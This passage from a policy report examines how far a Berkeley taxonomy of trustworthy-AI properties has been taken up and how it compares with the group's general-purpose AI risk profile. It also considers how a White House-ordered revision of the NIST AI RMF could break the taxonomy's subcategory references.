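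Other notices help people find the taxonomy, but they are weaker evidence of uptake because they don't show that anyone used it. Knowledgespeak reported that the paper had come out. The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, lists it with an abstract, author and date, and NIST's collection of crosswalks includes a summary.

### Citations and reports of use

The clearest citation of the taxonomy comes from CLTC itself. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's guidance for companies that develop large models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. It cites the taxonomy and another 2023 paper, by Wang and colleagues, to support the point that large models raise some particular issues under Govern 1.2, which covers building the characteristics into an organisation's policies.

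About 25 short examples follow, under NIST's seven characteristics and an eighth heading, "Responsible". These headings closely match the eight Baudoin listed for the taxonomy. Under privacy, for instance, developers should let people opt out of uses of their data. Under accountability and transparency, they should "allow people to opt out" and offer redress to people a system has harmed. The eighth heading includes effects on labour markets, supply chains and natural resources.

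The taxonomy therefore probably influenced how the Berkeley group explains trustworthiness. But Barrett and colleagues do not indicate which examples come from Newman's paper and which from the other one. Their passage also keeps the taxonomy's headings but omits the links to lifecycle stages that distinguish the taxonomy from other lists.

Because Newman co-wrote the profile, the citation shows continuity within one research group, not independent uptake. The profile could still bring some of the taxonomy's ideas to outsiders, since it has readers elsewhere. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), for example, lists it in its references.

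NIST publishes examples of the AI RMF in practice on its *Use Cases* page, grouped under government, industry and academia, and invites organisations to submit more. An organisation that had used the taxonomy could submit its own example. NIST states on the page that it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach, so an entry for the taxonomy would not mean that NIST had checked whether the taxonomy works.

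Reports about the framework itself are easier to find. According to NIST's *Workday success story*, the responsible AI team at Workday, which sells software for managing staff, brought together people from several parts of the company to write new guidelines. The team also updated how the company measures a product's risk, and matched both the guidelines and the risk evaluation to the AI RMF. This is Workday's own account, and it doesn't mean that the company's products became more trustworthy. But it shows that a company can find it worthwhile to connect its practices to NIST's framework, which the taxonomy should make easier.

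People may be using the taxonomy despite the lack of similar reports about it. Readers can download it without giving their names, and a team that consults a table while planning a project has little reason to say so publicly. But the taxonomy may also have been hard to notice among so much other guidance. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) warn that research meant to help practitioners can "easily be lost in the sea of collective AI efforts".

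The taxonomy has not been tested, which is common among AI risk management practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence that such practices work in the real world as limited. The Berkeley group did try out its profile, applying the draft guidance retrospectively to foundation models and publishing the results separately. Such a trial can show whether people can follow the guidance, but not whether following it would have made a model safer.

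### The taxonomy and the profile compared

Both Berkeley documents help people put the AI RMF into practice. The taxonomy lists the relevant AI RMF subcategories under each property, while the profile gives advice on what to do about each subcategory, often including extracts from NIST's Playbook and links to research.

| | Taxonomy (2023) | Profile, version 1.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A property of trustworthy AI | A subcategory of the AI RMF |
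| Systems | All AI systems | Large models with many uses |
| Main readers | Teams assessing a system, and specialists new to the framework | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Help with timing | A lifecycle stage for each property | Advice on when to repeat particular steps |
| Help with priorities | Left to the team | A set of minimum steps |

The taxonomy covers a much wider range of AI systems than the profile. A hospital that trains a small model to sort X-rays could use the taxonomy, but Barrett and colleagues do not expect developers of such narrow systems to use the profile. Some of the profile's advice would apply to a company that builds hiring software on somebody else's large model, though generally not the most expensive parts.

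The profile is much clearer about what to do first, which would probably help a team faced with the taxonomy's 150 unranked properties. Barrett and colleagues list nine high-priority steps, which involve 11 of the framework's 72 subcategories, as the minimum they expect of users. For example, developers should set limits for unacceptable risk, look for foreseeable misuse and test the model by attacking it. They should then check the results before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development.

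None of the 11 subcategories in the profile's minimum steps comes from Measure 2, the category that covers the seven characteristics one by one. A developer who followed only those steps would have to consider effects on fundamental rights and vulnerable groups under Map 1.1, but might not carry out the separate evaluations of privacy and fairness in Measure 2.10 and 2.11, which the profile covers outside the minimum. These priorities are reasonable for a document concerned with severe harm from powerful models, but a broad list of properties can draw attention to evaluations that the minimum steps leave out.

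The profile also deals better with the division of work between companies than the taxonomy's lifecycle stages, which show when a property matters most but not which company has to deal with it. Under Govern 2.1, each organisation should handle the risks for which it has the necessary information or ability, especially where it is better placed than others. The company that trained a model should run the tests that require access to the model or its training data. The company that builds a product on the model should examine the setting where people will use the product, and report any serious flaws it finds to the company that trained the model.

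Large models also don't fit neatly into the seven stages. Barrett and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train a model, analyse it, customise it, analyse it again and perhaps customise it differently before releasing it. A property that belongs to the testing stage would therefore come up several times. Their cycle also includes decommissioning, which has no separate stage in the taxonomy's grid. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them, so they have to consider decommissioning before release.

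CLTC has continued to use the profile format since then. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page profile for AI agents, published in February 2026 and again co-authored by Newman.

### What the White House ordered

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST's summary, the plan tasked the agency with revising the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says on its website that the revision is in progress, and no revised text had appeared by early December 2026.

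The order, as NIST summarises it, concerns references to three subjects. It does not mention deleting any subcategory, changing the numbering or dropping any of the seven characteristics, so what will happen to most of the passages below can only be inferred.

| Passage in version 1.0 | Connection with the order | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3, title | Names workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" | Whether NIST rewords the category or deletes it |
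| Govern 3.1 | Asks for "a diverse team", including a mix of demographics, disciplines and experience | Whether a version about disciplines and experience could stay |
| Govern 3.2 | None: it concerns the roles of people who work with or oversee AI | Whether it would survive the loss of the category around it |
| Measure 2.11 | None by name, but NIST's account of fairness refers to equity | Whether NIST counts this as a reference to the banned subject |
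| Measure 2.12 | Covers environmental impact, without mentioning climate change | Whether NIST reads the order broadly |
| Executive summary | Describes responsible AI as "equitable" and discusses sustainability | Whether NIST changes these words too |

Only the title of Govern 3 plainly falls under the order. Govern 3.1 probably does too, although the reasons for it are partly practical. Barrett and colleagues use it to recommend that staff from security, law, marketing and user experience look together for possible misuses, since each is likely to notice different ones. NIST could keep that advice without referring to demographics.

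NIST could follow the order literally and leave Measure 2.12 unchanged, because an organisation can measure the electricity and water that a system uses without referring to climate change. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation, so the part of the order about misinformation may have very little effect on the mapping.

The framework's executive summary supports the taxonomy's eighth heading, "responsible practice and use", because NIST uses the summary to define social responsibility and sustainability with reference to society and the environment. If NIST shortened this passage, the properties under that heading would have less support in the framework, even if the subcategory numbers stayed the same.

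The revision could remove the word "accessibility" from the core by accident. NIST's summary of the order does not mention accessibility, but the word would disappear if NIST cut the whole phrase from the title of Govern 3. The accessibility researcher whom Newman had in mind would then find nothing by searching the core for it. The taxonomy would be more useful to that researcher than it is now, provided its other references still worked.

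### What a revision could do to the mapping

The effect on those references depends on how NIST makes its changes. If NIST reworded an outcome but kept its number, the reference would still lead to the right place, though the reader might find less help there. If NIST deleted an outcome and left a gap in the numbering, the reader would find nothing at that number but could look up the outcome in version 1.0.

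Renumbering would be worse, because readers might not notice the mistake. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and moved the later categories up, a reader who checked Govern 3.2 to find out who should staff a human alternative to an automated system would find the old Govern 4.2, on documenting and communicating risks. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12 and renumbered the rest, a reference meant for environmental impact would lead to the old Measure 2.13, on whether the organisation's measurement methods are effective.

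Even deleting Govern 3 and Measure 2.12 would remove only three subcategories and renumber eight more, leaving 61 of the 72 unaffected, including Measure 2.5 to 2.11, which cover the characteristics of trustworthiness. The share of the taxonomy's references that would break could be higher or lower than 11 in 72, depending on how often Newman linked properties to the 11 affected subcategories. A thorough reorganisation of the framework would break far more references, but the order does not require one.

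Some signs suggest that NIST intends to keep the framework. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which it probably would not plan if it meant to abandon the framework. NIST has started to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, but its *Super intelligence* page, last modified on 30 September 2026, still calls the framework the AI RMF. If only the name changed, references to Map 1.1 would still work, although people searching NIST's website for "trustworthy AI" might miss newer material.

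Other policy changes have made Berkeley's guidance out of date before. The January 2025 profile refers developers to an executive order on AI that the government rescinded on 20 January, after the Berkeley group had finished writing. The group explained this in a footnote. It also planned to update the profile, perhaps every year. The profile prints NIST's wording beside each subcategory number, so readers can see when it no longer matches the framework.

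*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) starts from this problem. It sorts the requirements of the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and an international management standard into eight broad subjects that should last when the rules change. A separate machine-readable file contains the detailed links and records each version. The EU AI Act shows why this is useful. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, without changing much of what those duties require. Dhiman has not tested the approach in the field either.

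Dhiman also objects to tables that match one framework's clauses with another's, because they can make a binding law and a voluntary guide look interchangeable. This is a fair warning about the taxonomy's connections to European documents. It applies less to the references to NIST's subcategories, which point readers to guidance without implying that following it satisfies anyone else's rules.

The same separation would suit the taxonomy. How NIST numbers its outcomes does not affect people's need to opt out of an automated system or the stage at which a team should plan for it, so only the references would need updating. Until someone updates them, a team can use the taxonomy with a saved copy of version 1.0 and the matching Playbook, then compare the wording of each outcome with the new text once NIST publishes it.
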